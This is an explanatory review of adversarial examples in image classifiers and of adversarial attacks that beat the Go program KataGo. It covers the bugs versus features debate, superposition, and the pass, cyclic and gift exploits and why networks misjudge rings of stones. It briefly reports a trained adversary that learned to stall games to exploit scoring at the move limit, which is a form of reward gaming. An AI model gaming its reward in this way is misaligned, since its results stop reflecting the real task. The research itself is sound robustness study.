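Nakkiran showed that bugs exist, but he had to design an attack to find them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates how often an ordinary attack exploits one. The researchers attacked one network and showed each altered picture to four others of the same design, trained from different random starting points. They measured how far the four networks' average output moved from its value on the original picture, and divided that by the typical distance between natural pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means the alteration also moved the other networks' output to the new class, so the attack probably used patterns in the data. A score near 0 suggests the attack exploited a bug peculiar to the attacked network.

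The table shows how many successful attacks on CIFAR-10 score below 0.10. Its last two columns cover sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low even when the network's weights change slightly.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Ordinary training: accuracy under attack | Likely bugs | Sharpness-aware training: accuracy under attack | Likely bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
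| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Bugs dominate when the attacker can change the image only very slightly, but they almost disappear at 8/255, a common limit in this research. When larger changes are allowed, an ordinary attack mostly manipulates features. The 2019 account therefore holds up better for larger perturbations than for very small ones.

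The two kinds of attack also differ in how well they survive changes to the picture. After the kinds of random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts used to train the network, ordinary adversarial pictures kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Pictures made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the right label.

Attacks that exploit bugs and attacks that manipulate features also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware training removed many of the bugs, but the change needed to manipulate a feature still had an average overall length of 0.38. Adversarial training raised that length to 1.61 and also gave some protection against bugs. If all attacks had one cause, sharpness-aware training should also have made features harder to manipulate.

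At 8/255, a network trained on the robustified pictures got only 2.0% of attacked pictures right, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Little of this gap came from robust features leaving the network exposed to bugs, since only 9.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10 on the same measure, as bugs would. The network had gone back to using non-robust features, which the robustified pictures still contained.

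*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* had already found signs that filtering a data set does not cleanly separate robust from non-robust features. Classifiers trained on pictures relabelled by a fixed rule should have learned only non-robust features, but they scored 22% to 25% on robustified pictures in nine classes, where guessing gives 11%. This result answers Li and colleagues' inference, but it also weakens the robustified data set as evidence about what robust features can do alone.

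All five networks share a design and a training set, so a defect that the design produces every time would affect all of them, and the measure would wrongly count it as a feature. The researchers acknowledge that their assumption may fail for some architectures and that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum.

### Too many features for the space

A different line of work looks for the cause in how a network stores its features. A layer with n units can hold at most n features at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most inputs, the network can store many more by letting their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. When the network reads feature j from the layer's activations h, it gets

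vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. The sum is interference from other features. It stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. Fifty features that each overlap with the target by 0.1, each raised by only 0.05, add 0.25 to it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small reconstruction networks, the kind that Elimadi later used. These networks pack in more features when the features are rarer. Vulnerability rose as packing increased, apart from a dip where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the packing.

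The researchers could not directly change superposition in ResNet18, a full-sized image classifier, so they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to split a layer's activations into separate features. These reconstructed the activations of robust classifiers more accurately than those of non-robust ones, which suggests less overlap among features. In the last group of layers, a strong attack also raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. The ResNet18 results show that making a classifier robust changes a stand-in for superposition, but they don't show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

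Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, which would make it a rival to the 2019 account. But they explain the relabelling result by proposing that attacks contain interfering combinations of useful circuits. If so, the added static still carries useful information, as Ilyas and colleagues claimed, and superposition explains why a small change can trigger those circuits. They did not test this explanation separately.

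*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) describes the mechanism precisely enough to predict individual attacks. In the paper's artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. The researchers could therefore recompute the right answer after every attack, and they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the right one.

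The network compresses the input with a matrix W and scores each class c with a vector w_c. The most efficient attack from class j to class k follows from the overlaps:

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Attacks found by ordinary search closely matched this direction. Their cosine similarity to it was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match, while random directions averaged 0. When the network had one dimension per class, so the classes did not need to overlap, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

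How often attacks transferred between separately trained networks depended on how correlated the inputs were. With uncorrelated inputs, the networks arranged their features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and transfer rose to 98%. The task has none of the non-robust features the 2019 account describes, since every input number bears directly on the right answer. Attacks can therefore transfer almost perfectly without such features, because networks compress the same data in the same way.

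The theory explains less about realistic classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, and compared each attack's effect on non-target classes with the effect that overlap predicts. With two dimensions for ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but accuracy on clean pictures was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks on the ten-dimensional network still succeeded, so overlap in the final layer explains little of their form. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and present it as a complement to existing explanations.

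The 2019 account by Ilyas and colleagues treats robustness as a property of a feature, given the data and the allowed changes to the input. Stevinson and colleagues differ on this one point. They hold that the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it separately and brittle in one where it overlaps with others.

Elimadi tried to join the two theories in August 2026. Adversarial training dropped exactly the features built to be fragile. Elimadi infers from this that robust training discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition. The dropped features also interfered with other features more than the retained ones did. These results support the 2019 account by locating its features inside the network, but the test was easy because the strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones, and the attacker's budget was several times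 larger than any value a weak feature could take.

The proposed chain also fails in some larger experiments. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured how many features a network effectively uses before and after adversarial training. The number rose by up to 100% on tasks with two classes but fell by as much as 60% on tasks with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. Since a network can become more robust while packing in more features, superposition can't be the whole cause of vulnerability, and adversarial training can't work only by dropping features.

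### A brittle pattern or a defect of the model

These results leave two possible explanations for any given failure. The model may rely on a pattern that predicts the right answer on ordinary inputs, which the attacker reverses. Or the model may have a defect, a region of inputs where its output is wrong for reasons unrelated to any useful evidence, as with the network that had memorised wrong labels. Better training can repair a defect without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs, whereas giving up a predictive pattern usually reduces it.

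Transfer between networks is only partial evidence for the first explanation. A failure confined to one network is probably a defect of that network, but a failure that recurs across networks may come from a shared pattern in the data, a shared design or a shared way of compressing information. Relabelling gives stronger evidence because it directly tests whether the attacker's changes carry information that helps on ordinary inputs.

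Because of Nakkiran's objection, meeting the formal definition is not enough to support the 2019 explanation. A model's own output predicts well on ordinary inputs, so if an attack can reverse it, it counts as a useful, non-robust feature whatever caused the error. Supporting the explanation requires identifying a more specific pattern, showing that the model uses it and that it helps on ordinary inputs, and showing that the attack works by changing that pattern to mislead the model.

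## How do the Go exploits work, and how often do they win?

An image attacker has the whole picture and can calculate a harmful change to it directly, but a Go attacker controls only half the moves. To reach a position that KataGo misjudges, the attacker has to play towards it from an empty board while KataGo chooses its own replies. Wang and colleagues trained a second program to look for a weakness, without knowing beforehand that rings of stones were one.

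### Training against a frozen opponent

The adversary learns much as KataGo does, except that it plays against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. Wang and colleagues call this victim-play. They train the adversary only on positions where it is the adversary's turn, because training on KataGo's moves as well would teach it to imitate them.

The attack also needed a modified search, because self-play search uses one network to predict both sides' moves and would therefore treat KataGo as a copy of the adversary. The modified search follows the usual formula on the adversary's turns, but on KataGo's turns it runs KataGo's network on the position and samples a move from the policy head's probabilities. This models KataGo accurately when it plays without search, but only roughly when it plays with search. A more exact version runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns, but takes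 4,096 times as much computation when KataGo uses 4,096 visits. The main results come from the less exact version, with 600 visits per move for the adversary.

The adversary's network starts from random weights, because the threat model rules out copying KataGo's. At first it loses almost every game to a strong opponent, so it learns little about how to win. It can still learn something from lost games because, like KataGo, it is also trained to predict who will own each point. The researchers also trained it against a curriculum of increasingly strong victims, using networks from KataGo's published training history. The cyclic adversary's curriculum had 28 stages, starting with an early, weak network without search, then moving to stronger networks, and finally to the strongest one with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits. The adversary moved up a stage once it won more than half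 its games, or more than 75% in the later stages.

Starting an adversary from a strong player does not seem to help. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report that an adversary that began with KataGo's own weights made no visible progress against KataGo in 50 million training steps. The successful adversaries use a network with about a million weights, compared with about 47 million in the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked.

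### The pass attack

The first adversary that worked had trained only against KataGo without search, using 0.13% of KataGo's own training compute. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games by getting KataGo to end the game at the wrong moment. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, describe the sequence:

1. The adversary secures one corner and lets KataGo spread over the rest of the board.
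2. It places a few stones inside KataGo's area, where a human player would regard them as dead.
3. It passes.
4. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passes too, and the game ends.

Human players would now agree that the stray stones are dead and remove them, and KataGo would win easily. Games between programs need an automatic scoring rule. The version of the Tromp-Taylor rules used here removes only stones that could not survive even if the opponent stopped answering. An empty region then counts for a player only if it touches only that player's stones. The adversary's stray stones stay on the board and touch the large empty region around them, so that region counts for nobody, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

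Some Go players doubted that this was a real exploit because KataGo would have won under human rules. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on the scoring rules used in these games at least as often as on any others, that the network receives the rules as part of its input, and that they had switched off KataGo's optional settings for human-style play.

KataGo's estimates were also badly wrong under those rules. In a sample of 250 games, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, and its network predicted an average lead of 134.5 points, but it won only 1.2% of the games. The adversary won 98.8%, close to the 98.6% its own value head predicted, so a network can learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's network had not learned to do so because such games look very different from those in self-play.

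A hand-written patch stops the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while it still has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,600 games against the patched program, which is almost as strong as the original in normal play. But the patch creates a new weakness, because the program can't pass in a standoff called seki, where whoever moves first loses stones. One later adversary learned to win by setting up such standoffs. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested their next attack on the unpatched program, to make sure that the attack did not depend on the patch.

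### The cyclic attack

When the researchers repeated the training against patched KataGo, the new adversary learned to capture rings. An expert player on the team analysed a typical game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary played poor moves from the start, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it stayed close to the edges, which left the centre to KataGo.

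At move 74 the adversary began to use its "dead" stones in an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, it led KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group and then surrounded it from outside. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves and won by a huge margin. The expert thought that even someone who had played for a few months might have found them. After move 189 KataGo could no longer save the group, although the game went on for another 109 moves.

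The finished adversary won most of its games even against very large searches:

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two win rates come from few games. A 72% win rate over 50 games is consistent with a true rate of about 58% to 84%, so the drop from 82% could be chance, but the drop from 97.3% could not.

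Training this adversary took about 14% of the compute that Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo. The late stages of the curriculum used most of it, because each game against a deeply searching victim takes a lot of compute. A version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues later raised the estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the 14% to about 10%.

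The attack depends on one capture. The adversary gives up most of the board to get the ring built, so it has almost nothing left if the ring survives. In ten sample games at 4,096 visits on the project's web page *Cyclic attack*, the adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The team's expert examined ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, the adversary had built a ring or come within one stone of it. In six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement before the adversary had a clear chance to capture. In the other four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or within a turn, but let KataGo save it.

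KataGo's win estimates give almost no warning of a loss. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo rates its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring. In some games KataGo's estimate swings wildly before settling on a loss, while the adversary's estimate changes more slowly and is less extreme. KataGo's estimate is already wrong in the middle of the game, when KataGo could still act on a correct one.

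### A winner that amateurs beat

The adversary that beats KataGo in 97.3% of games is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat the adversary by 36.5 points playing Black and by 65.5 playing White. Wang and colleagues put it on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and settled at a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

A single Elo rating cannot describe the adversary's strength. Elo converts win rates into rating points on the assumption that playing strength is a single quantity, and a 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. Tseng and colleagues' estimates imply a rating of about 5,120 for this version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, so the adversary's results against KataGo would give it a rating above 5,700. The highest human rating they cite is 3,877, so the adversary would rank far above every professional,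 but its other results would place it among beginners.

Novices have beaten the adversary, which confirms that it is not simply a stronger Go program trained with less compute. Its moves are not hard to answer, so KataGo loses because it misjudges positions that much weaker players handle well.

The adversary was at some disadvantage against people because its search predicted their moves using KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, because their adversaries also do worse against versions of KataGo they weren't trained against.

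### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues found a different exploit in a KataGo network from December 2023, after a year of extra training on ring positions. They started their adversary from a version of the cyclic adversary saved before it had learned to build rings, to encourage it to explore other strategies. For a while, it learned to stall, using long fights over repeated captures to drag games out to the move limit, when the training program scored the board as it stood. The researchers began counting these games as losses for the adversary, which reduced them from 59% to 22% of games, and a heavier penalty then ended the stalling.

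The strategy that the adversary finally learned depends on a sequence that Go players call "sending two, returning one". It involves three neighbouring points, shown here without the stones around them, with X for KataGo and O for the adversary:

```
. X .    before the gift
X X .    KataGo adds a second stone
. . O    the adversary captures both
. X .    KataGo's recapture, which the rules forbid
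```

The last row is the same as the first, so KataGo can't recapture. It was playing under positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The ordinary ko rule would allow the recapture, because it forbids only a capture that undoes the opponent's previous move. Under superko, KataGo loses two stones and can't take one back. The adversary sets this up beside a group of its own that is otherwise dead, and uses the extra move to save the group.

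The project page *Positional adversarial training* describes one such game. KataGo estimated its winning chances at 98% by move 24. At moves 117 and 127, the adversary played stones inside KataGo's territory, where they should eventually have died. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and repeated the offer several times. At move 263, the adversary made one eye for its trapped group at the top of the board, and from then on another such offer there would give the group its second eye.

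KataGo gave away two stones in this way at move 344. The adversary captured them, the superko rule blocked the recapture, and at move 347 the adversary's group had two eyes. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but at move 366 it made the same mistake on the left side and fell behind for good. The adversary won by 10.5 points.

Unfamiliarity with the superko rule is unlikely to explain the mistake, because KataGo trained under superko rules and one of its network's inputs marks the points where superko forbids a move. Tseng and colleagues add that the gift would gain KataGo nothing even if the recapture were legal.

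The gift adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network is already superhuman with an eighth of that search. Training the adversary took 6% as much compute as training KataGo. The adversary uses 600 visits, slightly more than its victim, but it can also win with far fewer. The researchers reduced the search of the gift adversary and two others that had also trained against KataGo at up to 512 visits, while leaving KataGo's search at 512. The three won between 13% and 29% of their games with no search, and between 55% and 91% with 64 visits.

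### What more search can repair

An unlimited search would correct any misjudgement by following every line of play to the end of the game, but a real search stops early, so the value head's errors enter its averages. Suppose KataGo spends 1,000 visits on a losing move. If 990 of them end in positions that the value head wrongly rates as a 99% win, and the other ten go far enough to reveal the loss and are rated at 1%, the average is still 98%. With more visits, the search returns more often to the opponent's replies that lowered the estimate, and the average falls. But the search must first reach a position that the value head correctly rates as lost, and the policy head may assign a low probability to the moves that lead there.

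How well an exploit works against search therefore depends heavily on how many moves separate the mistake from the visible loss. In the pass attack, only one move separates them, the opponent's pass. With 200 visits of its own, the pass adversary won every game in a sample against KataGo without search, but only 15% when KataGo had eight visits. A version that modelled KataGo's search exactly won 88% of games at eight visits and 8% at 16, and the attack no longer worked by 32.

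The gift attack still works at higher visit counts, but its win rate falls sharply once KataGo has more than 1,024 visits. Tseng and colleagues' explanation is that KataGo must search the area around the gift enough to choose the move, but not enough to see what follows a few moves later. If there are valuable moves elsewhere on the board, KataGo plays those instead; otherwise, its search focuses on the adversary's local continuations and is likely to find the danger. The adversary has to arrange the whole board to avoid both outcomes, which becomes harder with every increase in KataGo's search.

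The cyclic attack needs no such balance, because it works best when KataGo does not search near the ring at all. KataGo's decisive mistake can also come many moves before the capture, and the adversary can set up positions that lengthen this delay. It learned to do so during training. After about 220 million training steps, it was trapping large groups, often not rings, that KataGo could still have saved until just before the capture. This beat KataGo without search but almost never worked at 4,096 visits. The adversary switched mainly to rings at around 270 million steps, but it did not start to win consistently against deep search until near 500 million, when its traps took more moves to close.

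Wang and colleagues examined 25 games that an earlier version of the adversary won against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 25 that the final version won against KataGo with 10 million visits. From KataGo's last chance to win, the shortest sequence leading to the capture averaged 6.4 moves in the first set and 8.4 in the second.

The researchers also tested how much search KataGo would have needed to avoid the mistake. An expert chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, each one its last chance to win, and the researchers reran the search with more visits. KataGo preferred a winning move in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, and eight at 500,000. This test isolates the quality of KataGo's judgement better than win rates do, because a deeper search might also raise its win rate by making it less likely to build rings or by making its replies harder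 for the adversary to predict.

The win rates at high visits probably understate KataGo's weakness, because the adversary lost some games it could have won. It lost nine of the 50 games at 1 million visits, and in five of those it had reached a position where correct play would have guaranteed a win. It made mistakes in those positions because its search treated KataGo as a player without search. When the researchers let it simulate KataGo's search at those points, it found the right move in all five, in some cases with only ten simulated visits. Winning those five games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%.

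Wang and colleagues took five positions from the final adversary's games that had defeated KataGo at 1 million visits and had KataGo search them again with 1 billion visits, roughly 100 times as many as programs use in typical computer tournaments. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

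## Why does the network misjudge ring-shaped groups?

More search does not reliably save KataGo's ring-shaped groups, so the cause must lie in how the network itself judges them. David Wu, KataGo's creator, thinks the network counts a ring's liberties several times over. Wang and colleagues outline his idea, and Wu explained it at length in a 2023 online discussion, posting as polytope.

### Counting liberties round a loop

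All the stones in a group share its liberties, so a network has to combine information from every part of the group to judge it. In KataGo's convolutional networks of the time, information moved one point per layer. The components Wu added supplied only averages and maxima over the whole board, and these don't show which stones are connected.

Wu suggests that the network counts liberties by passing running counts from stone to stone. In each layer, it adds a stone's own liberties to the count received from the left in the previous layer, then passes the sum to the stone on the right. It does the same in the other direction. The stone's total is its own liberties plus the two counts it receives.

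Suppose four linked stones in a line have 1, 0, 2 and 1 liberties, and no two stones share a liberty, so the group has 4 in all. The table shows the total at the first stone, both for this line and for the ring formed by joining its ends.

| Layers | Total in a line | Total in a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 |
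| 4 | 4 | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 + 8 + 8 = 17 |

In the line, the total stops at 4 because nothing lies beyond the last stone. In the ring it never stops. By the second layer it is already too high, because the third stone's two liberties have arrived from both sides. By the fourth, the first stone's own liberty has come back to it from each direction. In general, if a ring has L liberties and a stone has ℓ of its own, the total at that stone after k full laps is

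ℓ + 2kL

The network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers, enough for a count to travel round a ring of twenty stones at least twice. If this inflated the count, the ring would look certain to win any capturing race.

The same rule gives the right answer for every group that branches without closing on itself, because there is only one path between any two stones and each liberty is counted once. Similarly, a program that moves through connected points needs a record of where it has been if the points form a loop, but not if they form a tree. To keep such a record, KataGo's network would have to label each partial count with its origin, which would take up more of the network's capacity. This would also be harder to learn, because the layers do not share weights and training has to find each step of the calculation separately.

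The network has no trouble with small loops, because a few layers can cover the whole ring of stones around a one-point eye and almost every game contains examples.

The hypothesis does not fit easily with the fact that KataGo's inputs already include liberty counts computed by ordinary code. Wu added them because Go programs sometimes missed that a very large group was about to be captured. The network therefore does not need to count a group's current liberties itself. But the current count does not determine whether a ring can still escape ten moves later, and the network must still combine information from the whole ring to judge that.

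The network may also misjudge the eyes of ring-shaped groups. When Wu prepared ring positions for KataGo's training in December 2022, he included versions of the same group with different numbers of liberties, and others with different numbers of eyes that look false but are real. If the stones on either side of such an eye connect around the rest of the ring, the opponent cannot cut either side off. To judge the eye correctly, a network has to recognise that both sides belong to one group, which a purely local rule cannot do.

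Large groups were a known problem even without rings. In the discussion of *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of the Go program Leela Zero, a commenter points to positions in which the program could not tell that a large group was in atari. The commenter concludes that such networks learn layers of rules of thumb that nearly always work, instead of one correct procedure. Wang and colleagues' expert found something similar in KataGo's early networks, which misjudged liberties in many kinds of position when playing without search. The count in the example is probably tidier than what the network actually does.

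### Breaking the ring

If the loop causes the error, opening the loop should remove it. Wu tested this with three kinds of position. In the first, a group surrounds an enemy group and connects back to itself in a loop. In the other two, it surrounds the enemy group just as completely, but its two ends meet at a crosscut, where stones of both colours cross diagonally and neither side connects. KataGo consistently misjudged the first kind and had no difficulty with the others. The result was the same whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or between the ring and the inner group.

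According to Wu, KataGo solves problems in which a group has liberties on the inside when there is no large loop, and fails when there is one. This points to the loop as the source of the error. It also answers an objection to the counting hypothesis, since KataGo's success on the ordinary problems might otherwise be a reason to doubt that counting is the trouble.

Wang and colleagues made smaller edits. They used one hand-built position, one from a human's win against KataGo, and one adapted from a game by their adversary. In each, they opened or completed the ring by changing the colour of one stone or two neighbouring stones, or by moving one stone a single space. They chose edits that hardly affect the game. In the position from the human's game, for example, the colour change alters the score by at most one point and doesn't affect the best moves or any group's liberties or prospects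 of survival. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the original and edited boards very differently.

Tseng and colleagues tested their own Go program on a similar pair of positions on an 11-by-11 board. Black is winning in both. With the ring intact, the program gave White an average winning chance of 79.9% over ten trials at 512 visits. After a one-stone swap broke the ring, it gave White 1.7%. More search also helped on this small board. At 2,048 visits, the program's estimate for White with the ring intact fell to 6.5%.

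The edits show that a closed loop triggers the error, but they can't show which calculation is faulty. Any rule that fails on loops would produce the same results, whether or not it involves counting.

Rings with a gap are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues' expert found a game in which KataGo misjudged a ring that still had one stone missing. If counts passed only between touching stones, the gap should have stopped them. Perhaps the network treats stones as linked whenever the opponent can't separate them. An adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained later supports this reading. It got its victim to build rings held together by bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones facing each other across a one-line gap. If the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner connects through the other. Strong players rightly treat these stones as connected, and a network that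 had learned to do the same would pass its counts across the gap.

### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues used their pairs of positions to look for where KataGo's calculation goes wrong. Each main layer of the network produces 256 channels, each holding one number, called an activation, for every point on the board. They ran the network without search on both positions in a pair and compared the activations.

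Two or three channels in layer 26 stood out because their activations changed across the entire board when the ring was broken, although only one stone had moved or changed colour. The same channels stood out in the hand-built pair. They changed less in the third pair, in which the ring was alive anyway. As a control, the researchers used a position whose near-ring was already broken and moved a stone that had no effect on it. The channels showed nothing unusual.

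A second comparison ran nine versions of KataGo, saved at different times, on the same board position. The last two had been trained on ring positions. All nine produced similar activations up to about layer 11. After that, the newest version began to diverge from the rest, and the difference became pronounced around layers 21 and 22. In layer 26, the extra training affected the same channels as breaking the ring did, and in a similar way.

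The researchers warn that these channels may not be the root of the problem, because the newest network's activations diverge several layers earlier. The channels also change at every point, so they seem to represent something about the whole game, such as who is winning, rather than the liberty count of one group. The sign of their activations depends on whose turn it is, which would make sense if they described the game from the point of view of the player to move. The channels may therefore reflect the misjudgement rather than cause it. Wang and colleagues did not alter them to see whether the evaluation would change, so the experiment shows only a correlation.

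Wu was more than 70% confident in his general explanation, that a convolutional network has seen too few large rings to learn the correct method, but allowed that he might be wrong about details of the count. The edits and the activations both fit his explanation, but neither shows a count going repeatedly around a ring.

### Is convolution to blame?

All the well-known programs that lost to the cyclic attack probably used convolutional networks. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, three programs developed separately from KataGo, on ring positions and found that they made the same gross errors. Convolution was an obvious possible cause, since information in a convolutional network has to travel from neighbour to neighbour.

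The team behind the cyclic attack first tried convolutional networks with larger filters, so that each layer took in a wider area. This did not help, but the networks had learned from KataGo's old self-play games, so the error might have come from those games.

Tseng and colleagues removed both doubts by training a vision transformer from scratch. In this kind of network, distant points can share information directly. The model had 16 layers, divided the board into patches of two by two points, and learned only from self-play games by it and its smaller predecessors. It reached a professional standard and won two of three games against professional players. The researchers estimated that, at 65,536 visits per move, its rating was slightly above that of the strongest human.

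An adversary retrained against the transformer beat it in 78% of games at that level of search, again by capturing rings. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, also won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Amateurs beat this adversary, so it could hardly have won any of these few games through good play.

The retrained adversary still beat the transformer on a 13-by-13 board, much as the original adversary had beaten KataGo on boards down to 12 by 12. The misjudged 11-by-11 position described above also came from this transformer. These results count against the objection that 16 layers are too few to analyse a ring that spans much of the board, because smaller boards should make the task easier. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness, though they allow that a much deeper transformer, or another design, might avoid it.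 The transformer had also trained for far less time than the KataGo network in the original attack, about 563 days on one V100 graphics processor compared with more than 21,000.

The result doesn't rule out a weaker form of Wu's counting idea. A transformer doesn't have to pass counts between neighbours, but it still has to work out which stones belong together, and it could learn a shortcut that fails on loops in much the same way. Before the experiment, Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

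In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by contrast, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that changing the architecture helps considerably. Their hybrid network alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. They compared a ten-block version, including three transformer blocks, with a purely convolutional network of ten blocks. Both learned from the same million games between strong amateurs on the Go server Tygem.

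For the ring test, the researchers used 24 games in which Wang and colleagues' adversary had trapped KataGo. They first had each network predict who would own the stones at the end, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and measured the average squared error. They then had the adversary play each network from openings in which the ring was already on the board, 30 times per opening, which made 720 games. A third test covered ladders, which can also run across the whole board.

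| Test | Convolutional network | Hybrid network |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on rings | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Games in which the attack succeeded | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

A network that always answered 0, predicting neither a win nor a loss, would have an error of 1. The convolutional network had a much higher error, so its predictions were often confident and wrong. The hybrid's error was 1.07, about the same as always answering 0. If all the hybrid's predictions were fully confident, that error would mean it was wrong about 27% of the time, which is close to the share of games it lost.

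The two networks had the same number of blocks and the same training games, so the difference in design probably explains most of the improvement. Tseng and colleagues found weaker evidence that design matters. They trained a small convolutional network by the same method as their transformer, and it became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. Convolution seems to make the error more likely but not to be necessary for it.

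However, Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against the hybrid. The pure transformer also looked fairly safe against the original adversary, but then lost most of its games to one trained against it. The hybrid's 23.91% therefore measures how well it handles rings made for KataGo, and an adversary trained against the hybrid might do better.

Ju and colleagues also drew attention maps, which show how strongly a transformer block draws on each point of the board when it processes a given point. In one map, the block drew only on white stones that would survive to the end of the game, which were scattered over the whole board. This suggests that the hybrid combines information about life and death from distant parts of the board. However, the researchers selected individual maps that matched familiar Go ideas, and the maps show where information comes from but not what the network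 calculates with it. They did not use the maps to look for repeated counting.

### Too few rings to learn from

Wu's explanation also depends on a shortage of examples. He estimates that large rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, not counting rings that are safe for some other reason. As he recalls, a notable case comes up in top professional play only once every few years, and it usually makes the Go news.

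Learning to judge positions with ring-shaped groups would barely reduce a network's average error. A common measure of error for a prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the player who went on to win. Suppose a ring appears in one position in 1,000 and the network gives the true winner only a 1% chance. The error on those positions is 4.6, which is large, but it adds only 0.0046 to the average over all positions. The network could offset this by raising its probability for the true winner from 60% to 60.3% in ordinary positions. Training therefore does little to make the network use capacity on a more complicated method when the simple one almost always works.

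The examples are also spread thinly over many different situations. Wu notes that rings vary in, among other things, their size, whether they contain an eye and how large it is, whether the group inside is alive, and whether the ring is racing against a group outside. Ko fights can complicate any of these. Ordinary capturing races vary just as much, but self-play produces them constantly. Wu thinks that what the network learns from ordinary races does not carry over well enough to rings, so it has to learn many kinds of ring separately from very few games. This would help explain why training on some ring positions has not fully removed the weakness.

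Self-play can keep the examples scarce. The same network chooses the moves for both sides, so if it wrongly rates a ring as safe, the attacking side doesn't try to surround it and the defending side isn't penalized for leaving it weak. The games then contain no evidence of the mistake. The cyclic attack is especially hard to discover through self-play because it begins with bad moves that give up most of the board, which a strong player would avoid unless it already rated the ring as capturable.

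Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, now that a transformer has failed too. They suggest that a program whose only opponent has the same strength and way of judging positions may explore too little and settle on a method that fails badly on rings. The proof that idealised self-play leads to unexploitable play does not rule this out, because the idealised player finds the best possible reply to its opponent at every stage. KataGo's training finds only the replies that its network and a limited search lead it to try.

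The researchers' transformer had another weakness that fits this explanation. In one game against a professional, it misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated opening sequence, and never caught up. Early versions of KataGo had trouble with the same sequence. Wu responded by adding positions to the training by hand, and KataGo now starts about 14% of its self-play games from positions that rarely arise naturally. The transformer's training included no such positions, and self-play alone did not teach it the sequence.

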